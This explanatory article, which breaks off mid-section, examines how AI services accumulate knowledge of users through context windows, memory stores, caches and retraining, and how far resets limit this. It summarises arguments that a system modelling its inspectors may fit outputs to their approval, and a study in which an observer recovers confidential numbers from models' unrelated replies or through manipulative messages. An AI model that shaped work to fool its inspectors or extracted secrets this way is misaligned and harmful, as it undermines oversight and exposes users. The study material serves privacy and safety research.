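# Resets, memory limits and retraining: can an AI system be kept from accumulating knowledge of its users?

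## What does it mean for an AI system to start fresh on every query?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies offer these models as services, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and people use them to draft letters, repair code or ask about a rash. Almost every request contains some information about the person making it, and whether that information accumulates depends on what the service keeps.

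An operator can reset a model to the same stored starting state before each new query, which should remove whatever the system took in from earlier queries. Most services do only a partial reset. The model is one part of a larger system, and other parts can keep information about users. The next version of the model can also learn this information if the company trains it on what users typed.

### Where a deployed system can hold information

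State is anything that persists and that either changes how the system behaves or is something someone can read. The solver is the part of the system that answers queries, not the company that runs it.

The solver's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Answering a query doesn't change them, so the solver uses the same weights for the thousandth user of the day as for the first. They change only when the operator trains the model further on new data (fine-tuning) or replaces it with a different model. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

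The context window is the text the model can take into account at once: the question, any pasted documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the reply so far. Engineers measure it in tokens, or word pieces. According to OpenAI's developer guide on conversation state, one version of GPT-4o, an older model, has a window of 128,000 tokens, of which the reply can use at most 16,384. To reduce computation, a server may also keep a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results from the start of a prompt and speeds up any later prompt that begins the same way.

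A memory store is a database or set of notes outside the model. Software picks entries from it and puts them into the context window, so for the model a remembered fact is just more text in the prompt. In an early example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish and later asks for help with the child's birthday card, and ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI's later *Memory in ChatGPT* lists a wider range of possible sources: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Through Gmail, a store may come to hold details about people who have emailed the user but never used ChatGPT.

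The operator also keeps logs, which are copies of users' conversations. These do not change the system's next answer, but an employee or a court may read them, and the company may later train on them. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, unless the company has already removed the chat's link to the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

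### What a reset clears

A reset in the strict sense empties the context window but leaves the weights unchanged, because they are part of the state the solver returns to. It doesn't affect the memory store or the logs, which are outside the solver. Whether it clears the prompt cache depends on how the operator built the server.

Developers who use a model through its programming interface get something close to this by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface to Claude as "stateless", which means the developer's program has to send the full conversation history with each request. In its example, a user sends a greeting, receives one back and then asks a question. The first request has 12 input tokens. The second has 30 because it contains the greeting, the reply and the question, and the model processes all of it from the beginning. The model has no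 record of its own to check this history against, so a developer can invent earlier replies and Claude will continue from them.

A conversation over a stateless interface has as much memory as any other conversation, because the client stores the history and resends it with every message. An episode is one stretch of work from a fixed start to an end, after which the solver's working memory disappears. It lasts as long as the client keeps resending the history, which may be for hundreds of requests.

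Both companies can also store the history on their own servers. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless", yet the same guide recommends an interface that keeps state. That interface saves each response for 30 days unless the developer switches storage off. The 30-day limit does not apply to its conversation objects, which developers can reuse across sessions and devices. In Anthropic's counterpart, still in beta, a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. With server storage, the client doesn't have to resend earlier text, but that text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it at every step of a chain.

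The closest thing to a reset in ChatGPT is the temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat stays out of the user's history, creates no memories and is not used for training. Before the first message, though, the user chooses between a personalized version, which can still read existing memories, and an unpersonalized one, which cannot. OpenAI may keep a copy of either for up to 30 days. The user can also undo the reset by saving the chat, which turns it into an ordinary one that memory may draw on.

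Even in the unpersonalized setting, with memory switched off, ChatGPT can use one kind of information from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of, for example, suicidal intent. A separate model writes these notes, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

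### Drexler's checkpoint/restart

Before these products existed, K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed resets as a safety measure in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumed a future in which AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, nobody can see how they work inside, and commercial pressure ensures that people use them anyway. His plan begins by reducing a system to the smallest version that can still learn, an approach based on minimum description length (MDL). Its builders then control what they teach it, and checkpoint/restart controls what it retains from its work.

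Drexler granted that tasks can carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. Anyone who reads a request to design a bridge, for example, can infer something about the site and the client. But he argued that the information arriving with a stream of tasks "need not be cumulative". If the system starts each task from the same saved state, it keeps nothing it learned from earlier tasks.

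The point is easy to put in symbols. Let $s_0$ be the stored starting condition and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ the queries. A system that learns as it goes updates its state each time, $s_n = g(s_{n-1}, q_n)$, and its answer to query $n$ is

$$a_n = f(s_{n-1}, q_n),$$

which can depend on every query before it. Under checkpoint/restart the answer is

$$a_n = f(s_0, q_n),$$

and no earlier query appears in the expression. An earlier query can get back in if someone puts it into $q_n$, as a client does when it resends the history and a memory store does when it supplies a note. It can also get in if the operator makes a new $s_0$ out of old queries, which is what retraining does. And the formula covers only the content of the answer. It is silent on the machinery underneath, where a cache may still hold traces.

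Drexler considered this ordinary good engineering, because a system that does not change from task to task behaves consistently and is easier to debug. He also allowed a looser policy in which the system keeps compact records of its products, such as theorems or circuit designs. He did not claim his methods could ensure safety on their own, since someone could combine harmless specialist systems into a dangerous one.

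### Two reasons for wanting a forgetful system

Privacy is the simpler reason for starting fresh. A record that no longer exists cannot be stolen or seen by a colleague who borrows the laptop. The privacy risk depends mostly on how much information about a person remains and who can access it, and hardly at all on how capable the AI system is.

The other reason concerns safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) sets it out, and was written by Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They imagine an advanced system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its makers test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs, arguments and metrics all look good. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should build one of the designs depends on whether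 the system contains a model of human judgement. If it does, it may have fitted its designs partly to what people approve of, and people's approval is the only test the designs have passed.

Bayes' rule shows how the damage arises. The chance that a design is good, given that it looks good to the inspectors, is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{looks good}) = \frac{P(\text{looks good} \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{looks good})}.$$

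In a made-up example, half of all designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of approved designs are good. If the system's knowledge of the inspectors raises the approval rate for bad designs to 80%, only about 53% of approved designs are good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence, meaning that the system's outputs share more information with the process that audits them. They add that a system with a good psychological model of people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so an ordinary bug could do more harm.

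They concede that even a system without human models would be under some pressure of this kind, because its makers will reject designs that look wrong and keep versions whose flaws they miss. They judge that pressure to be weaker. They also admit that abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Their argument rests on a thought experiment, without measurements, and they did not present it as decisive.

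Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about how to build very capable systems and did not discuss chat histories. But in a deployed service, users check the answers and decide whether to keep them, so a system that accumulates knowledge of its users also learns which errors they fail to catch. Resets limit that learning. They do not make a system as ignorant of people as Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, because today's language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and deleting a user's conversation does not change the weights.

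Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a more thorough version as "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that expose its inner workings to check that it considers nothing else. Hubinger saw large possible gains in areas such as protein folding, but also several weaknesses. A model that reasons only about its sandbox might still build another model that reasons about the world outside. The restriction rules out most of what people want from AI. It also rules out research on making AI systems safe, which requires thinking about humans, so the method could speed up technology without making the next system any safer.

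### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, accepted much of the reasoning but rejected the conclusion. He argued that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the remaining set. The most useful systems will obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, so they will understand people well, whether or not anyone set out to teach them psychology. Without this information, a system's usefulness is limited. Shah thought developers would accept that limit only in unusual futures, such as one with very strong global coordination.

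His other objection concerns oversight. Feedback on a system's reasoning, and not only on its results, is a valuable safeguard, but it inevitably teaches the system about the people who give it. A system without human models therefore has to do without much of that feedback. Garrabrant, who later debated the matter with Shah, replied that he expected people to find it fairly easy to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, but very hard to tell honest modelling of humans from manipulation. Shah was more hopeful about oversight, which explains most of their disagreement. He did agree that it would be worth steering AI towards tasks like physics and away from tasks like marketing.

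Resets avoid part of Shah's objection, because a solver that starts fresh may still learn whatever it needs during the episode, including a good deal about the user. It loses only what earlier episodes would have added, but that loss can matter. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, changes that included safety summaries improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These are the company's own tests, on cases it chose for their difficulty, and it gives no baseline rates. The mechanism is still plausible, since a request that looks innocent alone may look different beside last week's conversation, and a solver that starts fresh has no record of that conversation.

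### The four routes

Knowledge of users can build up in four ways, which differ in where it sits between one use and the next.

1. *Per-episode*: through the context window, within one stretch of work. Someone spends an evening in a single chat and asks for a lunchbox recipe without nuts, then for a clinic's opening hours, then for a polite note to a teacher. The model writes the note with all of this in view, enough to suggest a child with an allergy and roughly where the family lives.
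2. *Cross-session*: through a memory store, from one of a user's conversations to another. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter tells of once asking for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. ChatGPT has treated the dislike of lentils as a known fact ever since.
3. *Cross-user*: through something that several people's requests share, such as a prompt cache. A man pastes in the opening of a contract and the reply starts unusually fast, because the server had already processed the same opening for somebody else. He can guess that another customer has the contract too.
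4. *Cross-generation*: through training, from the users of one model into the weights of the next. A user clicks the thumbs-up under a helpful answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if that user had opted out of training. For business customers the default runs the other way, and OpenAI trains on their data only if they opt in.

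## Why do small leaks add up, and when does a reset stop them?

Under checkpoint/restart, an answer depends only on the stored starting condition and the current query, not on earlier queries. How well this protects a user depends on how much information one query reveals and how much a long run of queries would reveal together, both of which can be measured in bits.

### Measuring a leak in bits

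A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If half of a service's users have young children, learning whether a particular user does gives you one bit. A question with more equally likely answers gives more information, so identifying the right row out of ten takes about 3.3 bits. Uncertainty measured this way is called entropy, written $H$.

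Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For facts about a user, $U$, and something that may depend on them, $Y$, it is

$$I(U;Y) = H(U) - H(U \mid Y),$$

where $H(U \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after someone has seen $Y$. The result is zero if $Y$ has nothing to do with the user. It cannot exceed $H(U)$, because nobody can learn more about a fact than there is to know. Researchers in computer security use the same quantity to define a leak. In *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), leakage is the attacker's initial uncertainty about a secret minus the uncertainty that remains, which is exactly mutual information if entropy is the measure of uncertainty.

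In *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) consider an attacker who has a table of ten recently discharged hospital patients, with ZIP codes, ages, discharge dates and diseases but no names, and wants to find John Doe's row. A source will answer questions about his ZIP code, age or discharge date. The attacker starts with 3.32 bits of uncertainty. One strategy that stops after two questions removes 2.45 bits on average. Asking all three removes 2.92 bits, the maximum possible because two pairs of patients match on all three attributes. If the source shifts each age it reports by a random −1, 0 or +1 years, the two-question strategy still removes 2.31 bits.

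### What the solver can know

Let $X_t$ be everything that reaches the solver at step $t$, including any files or search results along with the typed text. Let $S_t$ be the solver's state at the start of that step. The solver has nothing else to work with, so the information it has about the user is at most $I(U; S_t, X_t)$. A weak model may fail to use some of that information.

With a true reset, $S_t$ is the same stored condition $s_0$ at every step and for every user. A constant carries no information about anyone in particular, so

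$$I(U; S_t, X_t) = I(U; X_t).$$

The solver has no more information about the user at the thousandth query than at the first. It can interpret a hint only because of its general knowledge of people, which it has before the user types anything.

Without a reset, each state comes from the one before it and the latest query, so $S_t$ is a product of $s_0$ and the queries $X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}$, with no other source of information about the user. A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, holds that no computation on a piece of data can add information about where the data came from. Therefore

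$$I(U; S_t) \le I(U; X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}).$$

The right-hand side never falls as $t$ grows, because an extra query cannot remove information that earlier ones supplied. A system that saves every word reaches this limit, but one with a small state may stay well below it.

A system's stored state can grow without its knowledge of the user growing. A pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tracked what twelve models stored about two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started with three facts and ended with more than 120 inferred attributes. The prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes, which favours growth, but two small models given the same prompt dropped 70 to 82% of their entries from one round to the next. Some of the inferred attributes may well be right, but guesses based on a model's general knowledge of people add nothing to $I(U; S_t)$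 beyond what the conversation supplied.

### A hint worth 0.007 bits

Suppose a solver is guessing whether a user has young children. The odds start even, and each query contains a hint, perhaps a request for a quick dinner at half past five, that points to the right answer 55% of the time. The entropy of a 55/45 chance is 0.993 bits, so one hint removes about 0.007 bits of uncertainty, and a solver guessing from it does hardly better than chance.

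A solver that keeps its hints can count them and go with the majority. Assume that the hints are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Out of 101 hints, an average of 55.55 are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs only 51, about one standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Out of 401 hints, the average is 220.55 and a majority needs 201, a gap of about two standard deviations, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The average lead of right hints over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the random scatter grows only with its square root, so with enough queries the lead outgrows the scatter.

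| Queries so far | Solver that keeps its hints | Information it has about the fact | Reset solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% right | 0.007 bits | 55% right |
| 101 | 84% right | about 0.5 bits | 55% right |
| 401 | 98% right | about 0.9 bits | 55% right |

At one query a day, 401 queries take a little over a year. The reset solver can guess each day and will be right about 220 times, but it cannot compare one day's guess with another's.

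The information grows more slowly than the number of hints. For independent hints,

$$I(U; X_1, \dots, X_n) \le \min\big(n \cdot I(U; X_1),\; H(U)\big),$$

and simple multiplication would give 0.73 bits for 101 hints and an impossible 2.9 bits for 401. Later hints partly repeat what earlier ones already showed, and no number of them can yield more than the one bit the fact contains.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the same arithmetic in 1785, about groups of people voting on a question with one right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem says that if the voters are competent and independent, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. In the example above, one person's queries take the place of the voters.

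Two recent experiments found little accumulation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) measured what an adversary learns by watching AI agents exchange messages, over horizons from 1 to 20. Total disclosure rose with the horizon, but 62% of first-time disclosures came between horizons 1 and 3, and the study found no evidence of sustained accumulation. In the six-turn conversations of *Loose Lips* (2026), leakage per turn peaked in the first one or two turns and then declined for almost every model. Whether six turns leaked more than one turn depended heavily on the model.

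This fits the formula, because both experiments concern secrets that an agent can state outright. Stating a secret reveals all its bits at once, and repeating it adds nothing. Leakage builds up steadily only when faint hints about a lasting fact are spread over many queries, and neither experiment was long enough to look for that. But the results count against assuming that every kind of leak compounds. If most of a secret escapes in the first exchange, a reset after that exchange comes too late to prevent that.

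### Ways around a reset

The equation for a reset solver depends on $s_0$ containing nothing about the user. That fails if the operator has trained the checkpoint on the user's data. The solver then knows

$$I(U; S_0, X_t) = I(U; S_0) + I(U; X_t \mid S_0),$$

and the first term is there at every reset. In the worst case, where training on the user's 401 queries preserves every hint, the operator restores a solver that is already right 98% of the time. Real training may keep much less than that. A restart cannot clean a checkpoint. In the plan by Drexler, the steps before the restart control what the checkpoint contains.

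History can also come back inside the query. Write $N_t$ for the new text at step $t$. If the client resends the whole conversation, then $X_t = (N_1, \dots, N_t)$ and

$$I(U; X_t) = I(U; N_1, \dots, N_t).$$

The equation for a reset solver still holds, but it no longer limits anything, since the current query now contains all the earlier ones. Changing the subject doesn't help much. *PrivDrift* (2026) tested this on three models, with 1,000 dialogues each. In each dialogue, a user disclosed a secret and then discussed unrelated matters for up to six turns, after which someone tried to extract the secret with varying degrees of persuasion. The secret leaked in 38.7 to 54.6% of dialogues, depending on the model, and adding unrelated turns did not reliably reduce the rate.

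The 84% and 98% figures assume that the hints are independent. Another account titled *Jury Theorems*, from the London School of Economics, calls the independence assumption "highly problematic" even for juries. Queries from one person overlap too. A hundred questions about one family holiday may all point the same way for the same reason, in which case they are worth little more than one hint. A solver that treats them as a hundred independent hints will be too confident.

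Repeating the same answer can even protect a private value. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of adding random noise to private values before an adversary sees them. When the system added fresh noise for every query, the adversary could combine the answers to estimate the true value more and more accurately. When the system stored the first noisy value and repeated it, later queries gave the adversary no new information. At 16 queries, the adversary's reconstructions were four to five times more accurate against fresh noise than against one of the methods that reused a stored value.

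Hints can also reveal more together than separately. Boreale and Pampaloni describe a row of numbered envelopes, one of which contains a secret bit, while each of the others contains the number of the right envelope. A wrong envelope contains no information about the secret bit itself, so measured alone it leaks zero bits, but anyone who remembers the number can open the right envelope next. Someone who fixes the order in advance may have to open nearly all of them. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is much faster, but it does not increase the total that can be learned. They prove that some fixed list of questions, longer by a factor of at most the number of different questions available, reveals at least as much.

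A solver that has been reset cannot use the number from an earlier envelope unless someone copies it into the next query. Users may do this without thinking when they write "as you suggested yesterday" and paste in the reply. They also respond to the solver's answers, so those answers partly determine what later queries reveal.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured that effect. They gave 300 simulated users 24 attributes each, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from real respondents to a US Census Bureau survey. Each user then had 80 sessions with a support agent. The agent started every session from scratch, but in one condition it received summaries of earlier sessions.

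In the opening message of a session, users stated or confirmed an attribute at almost the same rate whether the agent had memory (21.2%) or not (20.5%). After the agent had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. The agent with memory tended to build earlier details into its replies, often as assumptions, and users confirmed them or left them uncorrected. When the researchers edited the agent's mentions of an attribute out of its replies, later disclosure of that attribute fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message would predict. So the fixed-query model underestimates what a solver without resets can learn, because such a solver also gets the user to disclose more. A reset that clears everything between sessions stops this feedback.

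The users in that experiment were language models, and so was the judge that counted disclosures, although the researchers checked the judge's labels against human ones. In a pilot with eight human participants, all eight had more attributes inferred for the first time when memory was on, even though the researchers had asked them not to state any. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary use.

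### The solver and the observer

Everything above limits what the solver accumulates. An observer who holds all the queries and answers is in a different position. This may be the operator, whose logs contain the lot, or an employer who can open the account. With a reset solver, each answer $A_t$ comes from $s_0$, the query $X_t$ and perhaps some randomness unrelated to the user, so the answers add nothing to what the queries already reveal:

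$$I(U; X_1, A_1, \dots, X_n, A_n) = I(U; X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

The reset no longer appears in the formula. After 401 queries, the solver is right about the children 55% of the time, and the observer is right 98% of the time.

The observer can reach the same 98% without seeing the queries, by counting replies, if the reset solver mentions its guess in each one ("something the kids will eat"). The hospital source works similarly. Boreale and Pampaloni assume that it is stateless, but the attacker keeps notes and so still narrows down which row is John Doe's.

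*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider or company firewall could learn from the traffic of research agents, AI systems that browse the web to answer questions, when they run on the user's own machine. The observer cannot read the question, the pages or the answer, but it can see which domains the agent visits, in what order and when. A single question leads to visits to between 70 and 140 domains. A language model used these records to try to infer 32 traits of invented users. With three sessions, it inferred 6 to 10 traits with high accuracy for most users. With seven, it inferred 12 to 14, and in some cases 19. The attack doesn't depend on any memory in the agent, so a reset after each question would leave the same trail. Decoy questions, which the agent researches alongside the real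 ones, reduced the median accuracy for occupational traits by 24% but did nothing for behavioural ones.

The experiment by Kaneko and colleagues also has an observer. Whether or not the agent had memory, the software wrote a summary of every session into a record, and a model then tried to infer the user's attributes from the whole record. The agent without memory never saw its record, but the record still grew and revealed attributes. Early on, it sometimes revealed more than the record of the agent with memory, because users who had to explain themselves again each time typed more. By the later sessions, the record of the agent with memory revealed more with all four support models, and the gap generally widened as sessions went on.

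A reset therefore does more for the safety worry that Kumar and Garrabrant raised than for privacy, because whatever a system learns about its inspectors must be stored in the solver, where a reset can erase it. Privacy depends on who keeps the user's queries. Resets help with that indirectly, by leaving the solver with less information it can use to draw out revealing queries. Kaneko and colleagues got much the same benefit with memory switched on, by instructing the agent not to state or assume personal attributes that the user had not raised. But the records an observer already holds can become more revealing even if the user sends no new queries. When the researchers gave the same records to stronger models, those models recovered more of the attributes.

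## What can a model learn about a user within one long session?

A reset at the end of an episode cannot undo what the model has already learned about the user. Until the reset, the model can combine hints just as a system that never resets can, so resets protect the user less as episodes get longer.

### How long an episode can get

A context window of a million tokens can hold months of conversation. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the complete histories of ten people who talked to an AI companion, a chatbot used for company. All ten consented, and the researchers reworded the messages to hide the users' identities. The histories span 36 to 120 days and contain between 115 and 12,627 messages. Each one fits within a million tokens, so an app that sent the model the full history every time could run four months of daily conversation as a single episode.

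The heaviest user and the companion exchanged about 133 messages per day of use, and users wrote a little under half of the messages across the ten histories. Someone who typed 60 messages a day, each with a faint hint, would supply the 401 hints in a week, compared with over a year at one query a day. However, messages sent minutes apart tend to repeat the same evidence.

Other people spread their use over many separate chats. Heavy ChatGPT users can accumulate thousands, according to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026). Each new chat starts a new episode unless saved memories connect it to earlier ones.

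### Compaction

Even a full window no longer has to end an episode, because compaction can replace the older part of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* presents this as a way to extend the effective length of the context. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on the server, and developers can keep the last few turns word for word and compact again if the conversation grows long again. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for testing AI models, compacts by default once a conversation fills 90% of the window. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, it can also warn the model beforehand to save what it needs to memory.

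Let $M_k$ be the summary after the $k$-th compaction and $B_k$ the text added since the previous one. Then

$$M_k = c(M_{k-1}, B_k),$$

which has the same form as the update rule for a system that learns as it goes. Nothing returns the solver to $s_0$.

A summary will usually contain less about the user than the conversation did, but a description of a person takes up very little room. Kaneko and colleagues gave their simulated users 24 attributes. If each attribute could take any value on the researchers' lists, a complete profile would come to about 67 bits, which a computer can store in the space of nine letters. A length cap on the summary would have to be extremely tight to exclude such a profile.

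The summary's contents therefore depend mostly on the instructions for writing it, which the model may not follow closely. Kaneko and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their session summaries to record only what the user had said, but it also recorded values that the agent had introduced and the user had not corrected. If this happens during compaction, the solver's guess becomes part of the history it reads from then on.

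Anthropic lets developers replace the default summarizing prompt with their own, so a developer could ask for a summary without personal details and read the result. This is harder with OpenAI's equivalent, because OpenAI encrypts the compacted item and doesn't intend people to interpret it.

### Traits that nobody typed

In a single session, a model can infer much about a user that the user never states. Staab, Vero and colleagues call *Beyond Memorization* (2023) the first comprehensive study of how well pretrained language models infer personal attributes from text. They tested the usual protections, stripping identifying details from the text and training the model to behave acceptably, and found both ineffective.

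In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of a prominent open-source chatbot model. Their dashboard displays this "user model" during the conversation and lets the user change it, which changes how the chatbot behaves. A chatbot may therefore adjust its answers to an estimate of the user that it never mentions.

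In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred user attributes from synthetic dialogue histories more accurately than human annotators, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested models against a ten-item questionnaire. They usually came within one point of the human rating, a lenient test on a five-point scale, but did poorly at judging whether someone is outgoing. Fault-finding was also hard to detect, because people seldom use judgmental language unless prompted.

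Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from a US government health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about a difficult period, with instructions to treat personal details as private. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. In a separate step, GPT-5.4 read each transcript and guessed 21 attributes, making up to three guesses for each.

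On average, the model found enough evidence to guess at nine attributes per conversation, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right. That comes to about a third of each person's profile from a single chat. Accuracy rises to 94.3% if any of the model's three candidates can count as correct, but this overstates its ability, since one common attribute has only three possible values. First-guess accuracy ranged from 93.5% for marital status to 39.6% for how often the person gets emotional support, with occupation at 64.8%.

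Wang and colleagues ran the same model over transcripts of real counselling sessions. It again found evidence for about nine attributes, but not the same nine. It made a guess about age in 88% of the real sessions and 47% of the simulated ones, and about sex in 86% and 25%. Real clients mention their families and workplaces in passing, while the simulated patients kept to their symptoms. The real transcripts came without profiles, so the accuracy of these guesses is unknown.

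Conversation length had little effect on how many attributes GPT-5.4 guessed at. The simulated chats ranged from 6 to 34 user turns, and length explained only about 4% of the variation. In the real sessions it explained about 6%. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot with real users, similarly found that the accuracy of what the systems reported seemed to depend more on the kind and amount of information in the conversations than on how often people used the system. Users reveal facts like marital status early, often in one sentence, and a longer chat mostly repeats them.

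Months of conversation give a model more information about a user, but also more chances to make mistakes. Behnam and colleagues had three agent systems, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each companion user's full history and describe how the person thinks, feels and decides. They compared the results with reference descriptions that models had drafted and people had reviewed. The systems recovered 86 to 89% of the reference entries, but only 56 to 59% of what they wrote matched the reference.

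Some of the extra entries may be true details missing from the reference. But the three systems agreed with each other more than with the reference, which suggests that they infer too much about people in similar ways. Models also seldom delete such guesses. In the pilot from *The Personalization Mirage*, the five models that accumulated attributes fastest deleted at most 5% of them from one round to the next.

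### Secrets that show in unrelated answers

Information that enters the context window during a session can also affect what a model writes to other people. For example, an assistant that has read a user's calendar, health notes and bank letters may then write emails on the user's behalf. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* whether the recipient can work out what else was in the window when the emails do not mention it.

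They set this up as a guessing game. A referee gives a model some private text. An observer sends the model a number of permitted prompts, reads the replies and guesses whether a particular statement about the private text is true. The observer sees only the replies, but may prepare by querying the public version of the same model, with made-up secrets, to learn how its replies change with the secret. If $r_i$ is the reply to prompt $p_i$, the best guess is the value $b$ (true or false) that makes the whole set of replies most likely:

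$$\hat b = \arg\max_{b \in \{0,1\}} \prod_i P(r_i \mid p_i, b).$$

Each reply counts as one more hint, as in the example of the user with young children.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave eight proprietary models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The observer then made ordinary, unrelated requests and tried to recover the number from the replies.

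| Length of secret | Best recovery | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Every time, from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Every time, from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of the individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of the digits |

Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked no measurable information about secrets of four digits or more. The figures in the table are best cases, because they come from the kind of request and decoding method that worked best for each model. With two digits there are only a hundred possible secrets, and the observer had practised on all those in the test. This is hardly a concern at four digits, where almost all the secrets in the test were new.

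The leakage probably occurs because a model told to hide a number avoids writing it, so someone who asks for many random numbers can notice that it turns up too rarely. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression. Across the eight models, more suppression went with more leakage, although this mostly reflects the difference between the models that leaked and those that did not.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect on some models. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a long, formal confidentiality policy, the observer got 64% of the digits of a two-digit secret right. With one short sentence asking for privacy, it got 5%, which is below chance. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording. The observer's accuracy stayed at chance for other numbers in the same context window that no instruction singled out.

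Most of what a user reveals in a long session carries no such label, so the experiment on personal facts is closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 facts from one user's profile and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained classifier then judged from each text whether a given fact had been in the context window. The classifier's score, called its advantage, is the rate at which it flags facts that were present minus the rate at which it flags facts that were absent. Random guessing scores zero.

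The trained classifier scored 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that only read the text for mentions of the fact. In one case, the task was an email to a review committee about the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which both the classifier and the language model detected. The window also showed that the user had read two books on adoption. The classifier detected this too, although the email did not mention the books.

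An advantage of 0.319 is far from certainty. The classifier detected 64% of the facts that were present, but it also flagged 32% of those that were absent. When the researchers matched its false-alarm rate to the 2.4% of the judge that only read the text, it detected 14% of the facts, compared with the judge's 8%. The test also covers only one user profile and checks only whether a known fact was present, so an observer would already need some idea of what to look for.

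The number experiment requires stronger assumptions. The observer must know which model wrote the replies and be able to query it freely in advance. They must also know how many digits the secret has, because the decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The operator must have marked that value as confidential, but the observer does not need the operator's exact instruction, since decoders trained on one wording often worked on others. Preparing for the four-digit test on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $5,000, but the resulting decoder would work against every user of the same model.

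In these tests, most ordinary conversation revealed little about the secret. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended and multi-turn prompts revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. A supplementary test on six of the models used 178 prompts from real users and a one-digit secret. Even after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies, the observer recovered the secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 61% of trials. The wording of its replies must therefore have varied with the number.

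A long session doesn't reliably protect a secret either. Fairoze and colleagues also tested a hostile observer, who sent manipulative messages to a personal assistant whose files included a Social Security number. The observer obtained the first digit in most attempts. In those attempts, the observer obtained the other eight digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in 92% of cases when the context window contained at most 16,000 tokens of other material, and in 57% when it contained 64,000 to 256,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose with the longer contexts, from 41% to 53%. There were only ten trials at each context size, so the trends are rough.

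### Shorter episodes and what they cost

An operator could end episodes sooner. In the example of the faint hints, restarting after every 21 queries would limit the solver to about 68% accuracy, compared with 98% after 401 queries.

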